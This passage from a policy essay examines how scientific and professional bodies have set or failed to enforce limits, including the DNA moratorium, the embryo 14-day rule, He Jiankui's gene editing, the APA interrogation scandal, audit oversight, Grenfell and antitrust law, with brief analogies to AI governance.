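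Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that the meeting's real legacy is the approach to self-regulation it established, rather than any particular rule. The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy goes further, arguing that the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to take the public's concerns seriously (summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025). The criticism is fair, but the narrow agenda is probably also why 150 people could reach agreement in four days. If they had also had to settle weapons, patents and human genetic engineering, they might easily have failed to agree on any rules. The agenda of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 did include weapons, along with AI and the release of engineered organisms, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

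### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The best-known limit on embryo research came from a government inquiry, and scientific bodies adopted it afterwards. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around then, a faint line called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Embryos develop gradually, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Warnock defended this one partly by arguing that the public needed a clear limit and that days are easy to count.

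British scientists had a strong reason to accept the 14-day limit on human embryo research, because many politicians wanted to ban the research outright. In February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban it, but the bill later ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council, which funds research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, a professional body, set up a voluntary authority to license the work. In 1990 Parliament passed an Act that replaced this authority with a statutory regulator and made exceeding the limit a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

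The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) included the limit in its first guidelines in 2006. The society cannot stop anyone from doing an experiment, but universities, funders and journals in many countries use its guidelines when they decide what to approve. The guidelines matter most where no law covers the research. The US government, for example, does not fund research that destroys embryos, but no general federal law bans such research when it is privately funded.

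For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos barely restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, at Cambridge in England and Rockefeller University in New York, kept them alive for 12 or 13 days and then deliberately stopped. The British team would have committed a crime by going past the limit. The New York team faced no such law, so its decision to stop is some of the best evidence that a scientific society's guidelines can restrain people who are able to go further. But the team also had to satisfy its university and a journal, and continuing would have caused a scandal while adding only a few days of data.

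Scientists began asking to move the limit once they could reach it. In May 2021 the ISSCR took research beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work. A specialist committee could now consider such a project if it was legal locally and had broad public support. Robin Lovell-Badge, the British biologist who led the revision, and others argued that many miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, which scientists can barely study. The ISSCR did not set a new limit, which three ethicists and lawyers called a "grave omission" in a letter to *Nature*.

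NIH had loosened its DNA guidelines because the danger looked smaller than people had feared. The case for loosening the 14-day limit rested instead on how much more scientists could now learn by exceeding it, and nobody had shown that the old moral objection was mistaken. A critic could reasonably conclude that the society gave up the limit when it began to get in the way of research. A defender would point out that the revised guidelines still require public support, and that a safety policy is weak if nobody may ever reconsider its limits.

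The change has had little visible effect so far. The 14-day limit is still law in Britain and several other countries, although the British regulator recommended in late 2024 that Parliament extend it to 28 days. No laboratory appears to have published work on human embryos past 14 days, even though Chinese teams reported in 2023 that they had kept monkey embryos alive for 25 days.

Embryo models have also made the 14-day limit less relevant. Scientists make these structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, and by 2023 several laboratories had made human ones that resembled embryos of about two weeks. The limit does not generally cover them. The ISSCR had used a stricter form of review for models that included the supporting tissues, but it dropped that distinction in August 2025. It now asks that every three-dimensional model have a scientific justification, a defined end point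 and suitable oversight. It prohibits putting a model into a human or animal womb, and the update added a ban on growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive. Scientists are far from being able to do that, so the new ban does not stop any research they could do today. The same was true of the 14-day limit for its first thirty years.

### Heritable genome editing

If scientists edit an embryo's genes, the person who develops from it can pass the changes to their descendants. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this look practical, and in April 2015 a group of prominent biologists and ethicists called for a moratorium (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015, *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium*). The group included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter on DNA.

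The science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit that December. Its organisers said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. In a longer report in 2017, the US academies concluded that trials might one day be acceptable, under strict oversight, to prevent a serious disease when there was no reasonable alternative. They called for public discussion but no longer made broad consensus a condition. Some readers took this as a sign that the academies were moving towards permission.

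He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, edited embryos for couples in which the father had HIV. He aimed to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in October 2018, and the news broke in late November, just before he was due to speak at a second summit, in Hong Kong. A third child was born in 2019. By most readings, the project broke the academies' conditions because the embryos did not have a disease, doctors already had a safe way to keep a father from passing on HIV, and he had worked largely in secret.

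He Jiankui seems to have thought that his project met the academies' 2017 criteria. People who spoke to him in Hong Kong reported that he had read them and believed he had complied. That week he also published his own ethical principles for the technology, in a journal that later retracted them. Benjamin Hurlbut, who interviewed him afterwards, argues that He was less of a rogue than his colleagues claimed, because he had absorbed his field's expectation that somebody would go first and society would then adjust. He's account is obviously self-serving, but it exposes a weakness in the academies' approach. They had listed conditions without making anyone responsible for deciding whether a project met them, which left the decision to the researcher who most wanted to go ahead.

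Several American scientists had known or suspected what He Jiankui was planning. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, privately told him that he disapproved but did not report him. Stanford investigated and cleared three of its staff who had been in contact with He. The scientists had no obvious place to report a foreign colleague, and no rule required them to.

At the summit Baltimore called the experiment irresponsible and said there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". The punishment came from the Chinese state. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine without a licence. China's health ministry had forbidden this use of embryos since 2003, but its rules carried no serious penalties.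 In 2021 China made the practice a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

Scientists disagreed about what to do next. In 2019 Berg and 17 others, including two of the inventors of CRISPR editing, called in *Nature* for countries to adopt a fixed-term moratorium on heritable editing. The American and British academies instead set up an international commission to work out how a first trial might proceed. In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019) argued that this was premature and objected to letting one commission set the agenda for the whole world. In 2023 the organisers of a third summit still called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time".

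In another chapter of the book that Jamieson and colleagues edited, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge write that they know of no further attempts, but that they are "reluctant to credit the summit statements" for this. Their caution is sensible, because researchers may have been obeying the law or been deterred by what happened to He. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, and none clearly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial since late 2015.

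In May 2025, two learned societies for cell and gene therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade association, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Most of their members work on treatments that change a patient's own cells but not those of descendants. A moratorium would therefore restrict little of their work, while another scandal over edited babies might do it serious harm. That doesn't make them wrong, but they were not the people most tempted to break a moratorium.

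In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards heritable human genome editing. Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company said it would not try to start a pregnancy unless research showed that the method was safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates because American rules were an obstacle. None of the three start-ups had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025.

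### Climate intervention and mirror life

In October 2024 the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a learned society for Earth and space scientists, issued five principles to guide research on deliberately changing the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Under these principles, researchers should work responsibly, consider climate justice, let the public take part, be transparent and support informed governance. The AGU did not call for a pause in research. About 175 people had produced similar principles for the same field in 2010 at Asilomar, a site chosen to echo the 1975 conference there, but no major funder turned them into binding rules.

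The AGU can apply its principles to its own journals and meetings, but the researchers who want to publish or speak there were already under the most scrutiny. Harvard University abandoned a small balloon experiment in March 2024 after years of objections. In June 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea salt into the air from a retired aircraft carrier. A start-up called Make Sunsets had been releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide since 2022 and selling "cooling credits" to pay for them. Stardust, which is better funded and is developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025. Neither company needs a learned society's approval, but Stardust hopes to sell to governments, which might one day insist on something like the AGU's principles.

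Research on mirror life is at a much earlier stage. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which often recognise germs by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it could find enough food, it might spread with little to stop it. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts.

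Some of the 38 scientists had been working towards a mirror cell and, like Berg, gave up their own project. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages that other scientists could check. They estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

The group was not a professional body, and its members set up a non-profit organisation to carry on the work. At meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore in 2025, scientists largely accepted that nobody should make a mirror organism but disagreed about how much of the research leading up to one should be off limits. Mirror proteins and DNA could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would make those drugs easier to produce but would also be a big step towards a living mirror cell. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended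 a precautionary global moratorium on mirror life in 2025, but at the start of 2026 no country appeared to have passed a law against it.

### Why did some limits hold better than others?

| Limit | Who set it | Who could enforce it | Who complied | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some DNA experiments, 1974 | Committee of the US National Academy of Sciences | Nobody | Everyone, as far as anyone knows | The Asilomar meeting, after seven months |
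| DNA guidelines, 1976 | NIH, building on Asilomar | NIH and other federal funders | Most funded laboratories, with a few known breaches | Evidence that the risk was lower, from 1979 |
| 14-day embryo limit | British inquiry, then the ISSCR | Courts in some countries, elsewhere universities and journals | No published breach | ISSCR relaxed it in 2021 once scientists could reach it |
| No heritable editing, 2015 | National academies | Governments | Nearly everyone, but not He Jiankui | Still in place, with start-ups preparing to go ahead |
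| Climate research principles, 2024 | AGU | AGU in its own journals, funders if they choose | Too early to say | Still in place |
| No mirror bacteria, 2024 | Group of 38 scientists | Funders, if they choose | Everyone, but nobody can make one yet | Still in place |

Scientists often attribute the success of the 1974 moratorium to the small size of the field, in which most of the leading people knew one another. That surely made it easier to reach agreement and to put pressure on colleagues, but close ties can also help keep a secret. The group of people who could edit a human embryo in 2018 was fairly small too, and some of them knew about He Jiankui's plans without making them public.

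The evidence is better for dependence on one funder, because the DNA case allows a rough comparison over time. The same scientists faced the same uncertain danger throughout. Their voluntary agreement was fraying after a year, but the guidelines that replaced it lasted, with changes, for decades. Control through funding does not reach people who have other money, however, and American policy on embryos has widened that gap. Since the government refuses to pay for research that destroys embryos, it has no grants to take away from anyone who does it.

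Controlling access to materials helped less than one might expect. Before the 1974 pause, Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, asked other laboratories to agree to safety precautions before he would send them a potentially dangerous hybrid virus. Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke the agreement. Anyone can now order the ingredients for CRISPR, so nobody is in a position to ask for such an agreement. Limits have held far better when researchers lacked the ability to exceed them. That inability protected the 14-day limit for thirty years, and it is the main thing protecting the limit on mirror life. But it is temporary, and researchers can end it sooner by working on the permitted steps.

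Commercial reward may be the biggest difference between 1974 and later cases. Berg's committee acted just before recombinant DNA became lucrative, and within three years the race to clone the insulin gene had tempted a leading laboratory to breach safety guidelines. Climate intervention and heritable editing already have companies and investors, as AI did when people began calling for it to slow down. Money isn't the only motive. He Jiankui had business plans, but he also appears to have wanted to be first, which academic science rewards generously.

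Agreement about the danger of research is a poor predictor of whether scientists will observe limits on it. The scientists at Asilomar disagreed sharply about how risky the DNA work was, but they had all kept to the pause. In 2018 almost everyone in the field agreed that it was too early to create gene-edited babies, but one scientist created them anyway. The DNA scientists did share a belief that the pause would be short and that outsiders would impose something worse if they failed to act.

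There are too few cases to separate these explanations properly. The 1974 pause had nearly every advantage at once because the field was small, one funder dominated it, commercial money had not yet arrived and the pause had a foreseeable end. It is a poor basis for predicting what would happen with only one or two of those advantages.

The level of compliance needed also depends on the hazard. One breach of the norm against heritable editing put three children at risk, and the state could then intervene. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, a single laboratory could do damage that no court or funder could reverse, so a limit that 99% of scientists respected might still fail.

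## When do professional bodies fail the public?

Professional bodies have sometimes written rules that suited a powerful employer or their own members, unlike the limits on DNA and embryo research, which asked scientists to give something up. An investigation found that the American Psychological Association had shaped its ethics policy to please the military. American accountants reviewed one another's work and never failed a large firm. In England, no professional body could stop an untrained person from practising as a fire engineer. All three arrangements had defenders, and reform came only after a scandal or a disaster.

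### Psychologists and the Pentagon

The American Psychological Association (APA) represents psychologists in the United States and writes their code of ethics, while the states issue their licences. The APA had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the Department of Defense, which employs many psychologists and funds psychological research. After the September 2001 attacks, military psychologists began advising interrogators at Guantanamo Bay. By late 2004, newspapers were reporting that health professionals there had helped interrogators exploit prisoners' weaknesses.

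In 2005 APA appointed a task force on psychological ethics and national security. Six of its nine voting members worked for or advised the military or the intelligence agencies. They met for three days in June while APA's ethics director drafted their report, and the board adopted it within days as an emergency measure, without waiting for the association's elected council. The guidelines prohibited psychologists from taking part in torture but allowed them to advise on interrogations to keep them "safe, legal, ethical, and effective". The guidelines also relied on American law at a time when secret Justice Department memos defined torture very narrowly.

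APA's defence was that a psychologist could notice when an interrogator was starting to go too far, so a ban would remove a safeguard. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on psychologists being willing to challenge the officers they work for, and the guidelines gave them few firm rules to cite. By contrast, two doctors' organisations, the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association, told their members in 2006 not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would prefer to use psychologists.

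In a 2008 ballot of American Psychological Association (APA) members, about 59% of voters voted to bar psychologists from working at sites that broke international law, unless the psychologists worked for the detainees or a human rights group. The APA adopted this as policy but did not add it to its enforceable ethics code.

In October 2014 the journalist James Risen published evidence of close contacts between APA officials and the government. The next month APA's board hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. His team's report, *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), came out in July 2015. The investigators read more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people, according to Sutton (2015), who covered the report for the British Psychological Society. They concluded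 that key APA officials had colluded with the Department of Defense to keep APA's ethics guidelines loose, and that APA had mishandled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists.

The 2005 guidelines were almost identical to the department's internal ones, according to a summary of the findings in The DePaulia, a student newspaper. The department was deciding at the time how far to involve psychologists in interrogations, and APA officials wanted to influence that decision. Hoffman's team found that the officials had strong reason to suspect abuse and had avoided finding out, but it did not establish that they knew of torture.

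Several people named in the report dispute it. Morgan Banks, an army psychologist who had served on the task force, said he had been trying to prevent abuse, and asked whether the report was too much like a "prosecutor's argument to the grand jury", according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report*. Hoffman's team issued a revised version in September 2015. In 2017 Banks and four others sued APA, Hoffman and his law firm for defamation, and in 2023 the courts were still dealing with procedural disputes. The critics' objection to the format was reasonable, since an investigator hired by the board acted as both prosecutor and judge. However, much of the report's evidence comes from officials' own emails, which are harder to dismiss.

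Several of APA's senior staff left in the weeks after the report. In August 2015 its council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations, and from working with detainees at sites such as Guantanamo except on the detainees' behalf. Later that year the military withdrew psychologists from much of their work with detainees there. In January 2016 the Department of Defense asked APA to reconsider, but APA kept the ban. In 2018 its council rejected a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees.

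Physicians for Human Rights' *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report* argues that APA helped to shield the torture programme from ethical challenge. How much harm the 2005 guidelines did is uncertain, because the CIA had already carried out its harshest interrogations in 2002 and 2003. But the reaction of the military, APA's patron, to the 2015 ban suggests that APA had real influence over it and could have used that influence ten years earlier.

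### Auditors who reviewed one another

Listed companies in the United States have to publish audited accounts, and each company pays its own auditor. After Congress threatened to regulate auditors, their professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up its own system of checks in 1977. Every three years, each accounting firm had another firm examine its procedures and a sample of its audits. The firm under review usually chose the reviewer, and the largest firms reviewed each other. Reviewers left out any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit or an official investigation, so they skipped the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

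A Public Oversight Board of eminent outsiders supervised the system, but the accounting firms funded the board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reported more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at one large firm, mostly by staff who held investments in companies the firm audited. It asked the board to look for similar problems at the other firms. In 2000, the AICPA section that funded the board refused to pay for the work.

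Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Enron had kept large debts out of its accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. That same winter, Deloitte, a rival firm, gave Andersen a clean report in a peer review. By most accounts, no large firm had ever failed such a review.

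Defenders of peer review said that only working auditors could judge an audit, and that the aim was to correct mistakes, not to punish people. The reviews carried some information. In a 2005 study, the accounting researchers Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found that firms tended to gain clients after a clean review and lose them after a critical one. But the largest firms always passed, so this evidence is about smaller firms, which had less influence over the system.

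In the summer of 2002 WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, admitted misstating its profits by billions of dollars. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks. The Act restricted auditors' consulting work and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to take over inspection, discipline and the setting of audit standards. No more than two of the board's five members may be accountants, and compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund it. The PCAOB says it has more than 500 inspectors, who examine between 220 and 230 firms a year. It inspects the six firms with the most listed clients every year.

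There is decent evidence that outside inspection improved audits. Some of the best comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because several governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, which made a comparison possible. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after inspections of their auditors began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study measures fraud directly, and the countries that refused inspectors may have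 differed in other ways.

Inspections have also given firms a reason to cheat. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, another large firm, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. Some KPMG staff then reviewed those audit files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. The cheating suggests that KPMG cared about its inspection results, but it also makes good results harder to interpret.

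The board's position has weakened since 2025. In early 2026 the SEC replaced four of its five members and appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members* (2026). The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, a cut of 9.4%. The chair's salary fell from $672,676 to about $323,000, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) and Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. SEC chair Paul Atkins presented the changes as fiscal discipline and a check on a powerful board that might overburden firms. Critics worry that lower pay will make it harder to recruit people who could earn far more at the firms they inspect.

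After inspectors found fewer serious deficiencies for two years running, a PCAOB board member asked in the *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* whether this justified a smaller budget. The decline could mean that audits are better or that inspectors are looking less hard. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) accepts that audits have improved substantially since 2002, but raises the second possibility and asks whether softer oversight would undo some of the gains. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, which he said could let the board inspect more audits. It would also make inspectors more dependent on the firms' candour, which was a weakness of peer review.

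### Fire engineers and Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire in a kitchen at Grenfell Tower, a block of social housing in west London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. Contractors had covered the tower in panels with a highly flammable plastic core during a refurbishment that ended in 2016.

The consultancy Exova wrote the fire safety strategy for the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower. In 2013 it stated that the work would not make fire more likely to spread over the outside walls and that a later version of the strategy would confirm this, but it never produced that version. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, held Exova, the fire engineer, partly responsible for the building's dangerous condition (Sood and Lewis, 2024, *Grenfell Phase 2 Report*). Exova argued that the main contractor, which took over in 2014, had not appointed it to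 finish the job. The inquiry also criticised the contractor and the architects.

The inquiry also pointed out that the law did not protect the title "fire engineer", so anyone could use it regardless of training (Chevin, *Back to basics*). The Institution of Fire Engineers, the main professional body, could assess and register people, but it had no power to require registration, so it would be unfair to blame it for not doing so. Still, the voluntary system had left large gaps. The Fire Engineers Advisory Panel's *Authoritative Statement* (2025) describes a field with no single recognised training route, too few accredited courses, and inconsistently defined and monitored ethical standards. Other construction professionals often undervalued fire engineers' advice or left them out.

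Some fire engineers doubt that protecting the title "fire engineer" will fix the competence problem. Construction Management's *Will Grenfell fire engineer recommendation fix the competence problem* points out that Exova's principal fire engineer was chartered and had a PhD. She would have qualified for a register, but it would have let a regulator investigate her and her colleagues afterwards. A legal duty to produce a fire strategy might also have stopped the contractor from going ahead without one.

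The UK government accepted the recommendation to regulate fire engineers and set out its plan in *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025). It intends to allow only people on a statutory register to use the title or to prepare a building's fire safety strategy, the central task of the job. The regulator would set standards, accredit courses and discipline engineers. Everyone already in the field would have to prove their competence, however long they had worked. This is stricter than the approach of the American Board of Internal Medicine, which exempted doctors who already had lifetime certificates.

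Progress has been slow. According to *Single Construction Regulator* (Wilkinson, 2026), a transitional board was working on the details by July 2026, but the government had not introduced a bill and did not expect to start setting up a single regulator for construction before 2028, eleven years after the fire. Wilkinson, who advises the Institution of Fire Engineers, also warns that a competent engineer can still fail if the client allows too little time or presses for an unsafe compromise.

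The government also plans to make certification compulsory for fire risk assessors, who check occupied buildings. Grenfell's assessor lacked qualifications. Inside Housing's *Government to certify fire risk assessors* reports that the planned code of conduct would address assessors who stand to profit from the work they recommend, and that the government has set aside £15 million for bursaries and research in fire engineering. The government needs to train more people because a register tends to shrink the workforce at first. Building Engineer's *What to expect from Fire Engineering Reform* reports that when England began registering building inspectors, some stepped back from restricted work or left.

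The state also failed at Grenfell, because ministers and officials wrote the building regulations and were slow to act on earlier warnings about cladding. In autumn 2026 the police sent case files to prosecutors, including one on the housing ministry (MHCLG), according to the ministry.

### Does licensing make work better?

England's plan for fire engineers assumes that licensing will improve their work. Many economists would be sceptical, the best known being Morris Kleiner of the University of Minnesota. Like the R Street Institute, Kleiner (2017), in *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*, reports higher prices and little evidence of better quality in many fields. He adds that licensing makes it harder for workers to move to where the jobs are, and that most of the pay gains go to people who already earn well.

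Researchers usually test this by comparing American states with stricter and looser licensing rules. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists many of these studies. The institute campaigns against licensing, but its list includes at least one result that favours licensing. A 2020 study of midwives by Mark Anderson and colleagues is probably the strongest evidence for licensing that economists have produced.

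| Occupation | Measure of quality | Effect of licensing or stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dentists | Patients' dental health | None found |
| Teachers in New York City | Pupils' test scores | None found |
| Nurse practitioners | Deaths and malpractice claims | None found |
| Estate agents | Consumer complaints | Improvement |
| Midwives, 1900–1940 | Deaths of mothers | Fell by about 7% |

In the dentistry study, Kleiner and Robert Kudrle used the dental records of new air force recruits who had grown up in different states, to avoid the common problem that people choose where to live and which dentist to see. They found that dentists were more expensive in stricter states, but recruits from those states did not have healthier teeth. The midwife study compared places that introduced licensing at different times. At the start of the twentieth century, many midwives had no formal training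 and mothers often died of infections that basic hygiene could prevent, so even a simple test of competence could save lives. A stricter test adds less in a modern occupation where most people are already well trained.

Kleiner and Evan Soltas tried to weigh the costs and benefits in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*. They assumed that customers would be willing to pay more for a service if licensing improved it or made them trust it more. They estimated that this extra willingness to pay offset about 80% of the rise in prices, but that after counting workers' training costs, licensing still reduced the total value of an occupation to workers and consumers by about 12%. The estimate applies to occupations that some states license and others do not, which excludes doctors and most of the other cases where the argument for licensing is strongest.

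Kleiner's *Reforming Occupational Licensing Policies* proposes that states weigh costs and benefits before they license another occupation. Elsewhere he has argued for replacing some licences with certification, but he does not want to abolish licensing altogether.

This research is a poor guide to high-consequence work. It measures common results such as tooth decay and test scores, so a rule that prevented one catastrophic fire every thirty years would show no benefit in almost any of these studies. Customers' willingness to pay also leaves out harm to other people, such as the residents of Grenfell Tower, who did not choose the fire engineer. These gaps do not show that licensing prevents disasters, but finding no improvement in dental health is weak evidence that it does not.

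### Safeguards against capture

The most common remedies for a profession that puts its own interests first are to give outsiders seats on its governing body, separate the people who represent members from those who discipline them, and have another authority oversee the regulator. Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, has undergone all three.

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered about 250 of his patients over more than 20 years. In 1976 the General Medical Council (GMC) had let him keep practising after a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to obtain drugs for himself. Janet Smith, the judge who led the public inquiry into the murders, reported in December 2004 that the GMC had been too concerned with doctors' interests. Doctors elected by other doctors held a majority on its council, and she recommended ending that majority.

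The GMC replied that it had already reformed itself. In 2003 it had cut its council from 104 members to 35, with more lay people. The government pushed for further changes, and by 2009 the council had 24 members, half of them lay and all appointed. It shrank again to 12 in 2013, according to Civil Society's *Dame Suzi Leather to join governing body of GMC*. The British Medical Association continued to represent doctors separately. The GMC also moved its disciplinary hearings to a tribunal service separate from its investigators, and a body now called the Professional Standards Authority can challenge tribunal decisions in court if they seem too lenient.

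Smith had also criticised the GMC's plan for regular checks on doctors, known as revalidation. The chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, complained that a senior doctor could work for 30 years without anyone assessing their fitness to practise (Cole, *England to consider shake-up of medical regulation*). The government postponed the scheme while it dealt with Smith's doubts, and revalidation started in December 2012, eight years after her report. In 2026 the government consulted on replacing the law that governs the GMC. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) sets out a draft.

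These reforms would probably not have stopped Shipman. Smith accepted that the GMC had held no information that could have exposed the murders, according to 4NI's *Shipman Inquiry recommends changes to GMC* (2004). She also recommended monitoring death rates, and statisticians later calculated that this could have raised the alarm years before Shipman's arrest. Lay members may make a council less inclined to favour doctors, but they can act only on the information they receive.

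Giving representation and regulation to separate bodies would have helped more in the psychologists' case, because APA was trying to win influence at the Pentagon while also deciding what its members could ethically do there. Lay members might also have helped if they had been free to choose whom to consult, but they could have been outnumbered, as the independent psychologists on APA's task force were.

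An outside overseer's independence depends heavily on who controls its budget and appointments. Accounting firms could withhold money from the Public Oversight Board when it asked awkward questions. Congress gave the PCAOB a source of income that auditors could not cut off, but the SEC can still cut its budget and replace its members. Anyone setting up a body to inspect AI auditors would also have to decide who controls its funding and appointments. Giving one group the power to fund the overseer and another the power to dismiss its members would make it harder for any one group to control, but also harder to correct if it was doing a bad job.

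## What does competition law let a professional body do?

Competition law restrains professions that put their own interests first, but it can also stop a well-meaning profession from holding back something dangerous. The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. A few kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning courts will not consider any justification.

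A company may decide on its own to stop developing a product. But if it agrees with its rivals that they will all stop, customers have no other supplier, and they lose just as much whether the companies acted for safety or for profit. Judges would also struggle to tell these motives apart, since a cartel can usually offer a respectable reason for selling less. Members of a professional body often compete with one another, so a court can treat a rule they adopt together as an agreement between competitors.

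### How American courts have treated professional bodies

In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act applies to the "learned professions", which many professionals had assumed were exempt. Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb were buying a house in Virginia and needed a lawyer to check the title. The first one they asked quoted the fee on the county bar association's minimum fee schedule. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less. The state bar could discipline lawyers, and it had warned that habitually undercutting such a schedule raised a presumption of misconduct. The Court held that this was price fixing. The state bar was a state agency, but that did not protect it, because Virginia law did not require the minimum fees.

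In a footnote, the Court accepted that it might sometimes have to treat professional practices differently from ordinary business ones. Three years later, the National Society of Professional Engineers tried to rely on that footnote. Its code of ethics stopped members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that competitive bidding would encourage cheap, careless designs and that price competition would be "dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

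In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called the argument that competitive bidding leads to unsafe buildings "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The trial judge had made no finding on whether it does, and the Supreme Court did not think he needed to. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a society that thought competition too dangerous for its field would have to persuade Congress. The Court left room for a narrower ethical rule against deceptively low bids. A professional body can therefore tell members not to mislead clients, but its defence is weak if it argues that competition itself causes the danger.

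A body can also be liable for what its volunteers do. Hydrolevel, a small company, made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel after a short delay when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, and one of its vice-presidents was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the boiler code. In 1971, after Hydrolevel won over an important customer, the vice-president and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME about delays. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying the device.

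In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for its volunteers' anticompetitive scheme, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The volunteers had appeared to speak for ASME, and the Court thought liability would push the society to supervise them. ASME eventually paid about $4.75 million to settle. The case is an awkward precedent for AI standards, because many of the people who know enough to write them work for companies the standards would affect.

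Government backing does not automatically exempt a professional body from competition law. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Dentists complained to the board about people who whitened teeth more cheaply in shopping centres, and few of the complaints mentioned harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling these competitors to stop, although state law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that when people active in an occupation control its regulator, the regulator is immune from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the regulator's decisions and be able to veto them. A state licensing board for AI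 work filled with engineers from leading laboratories would need this kind of supervision to be immune, and few officials would have the expertise to provide it.

### The European position

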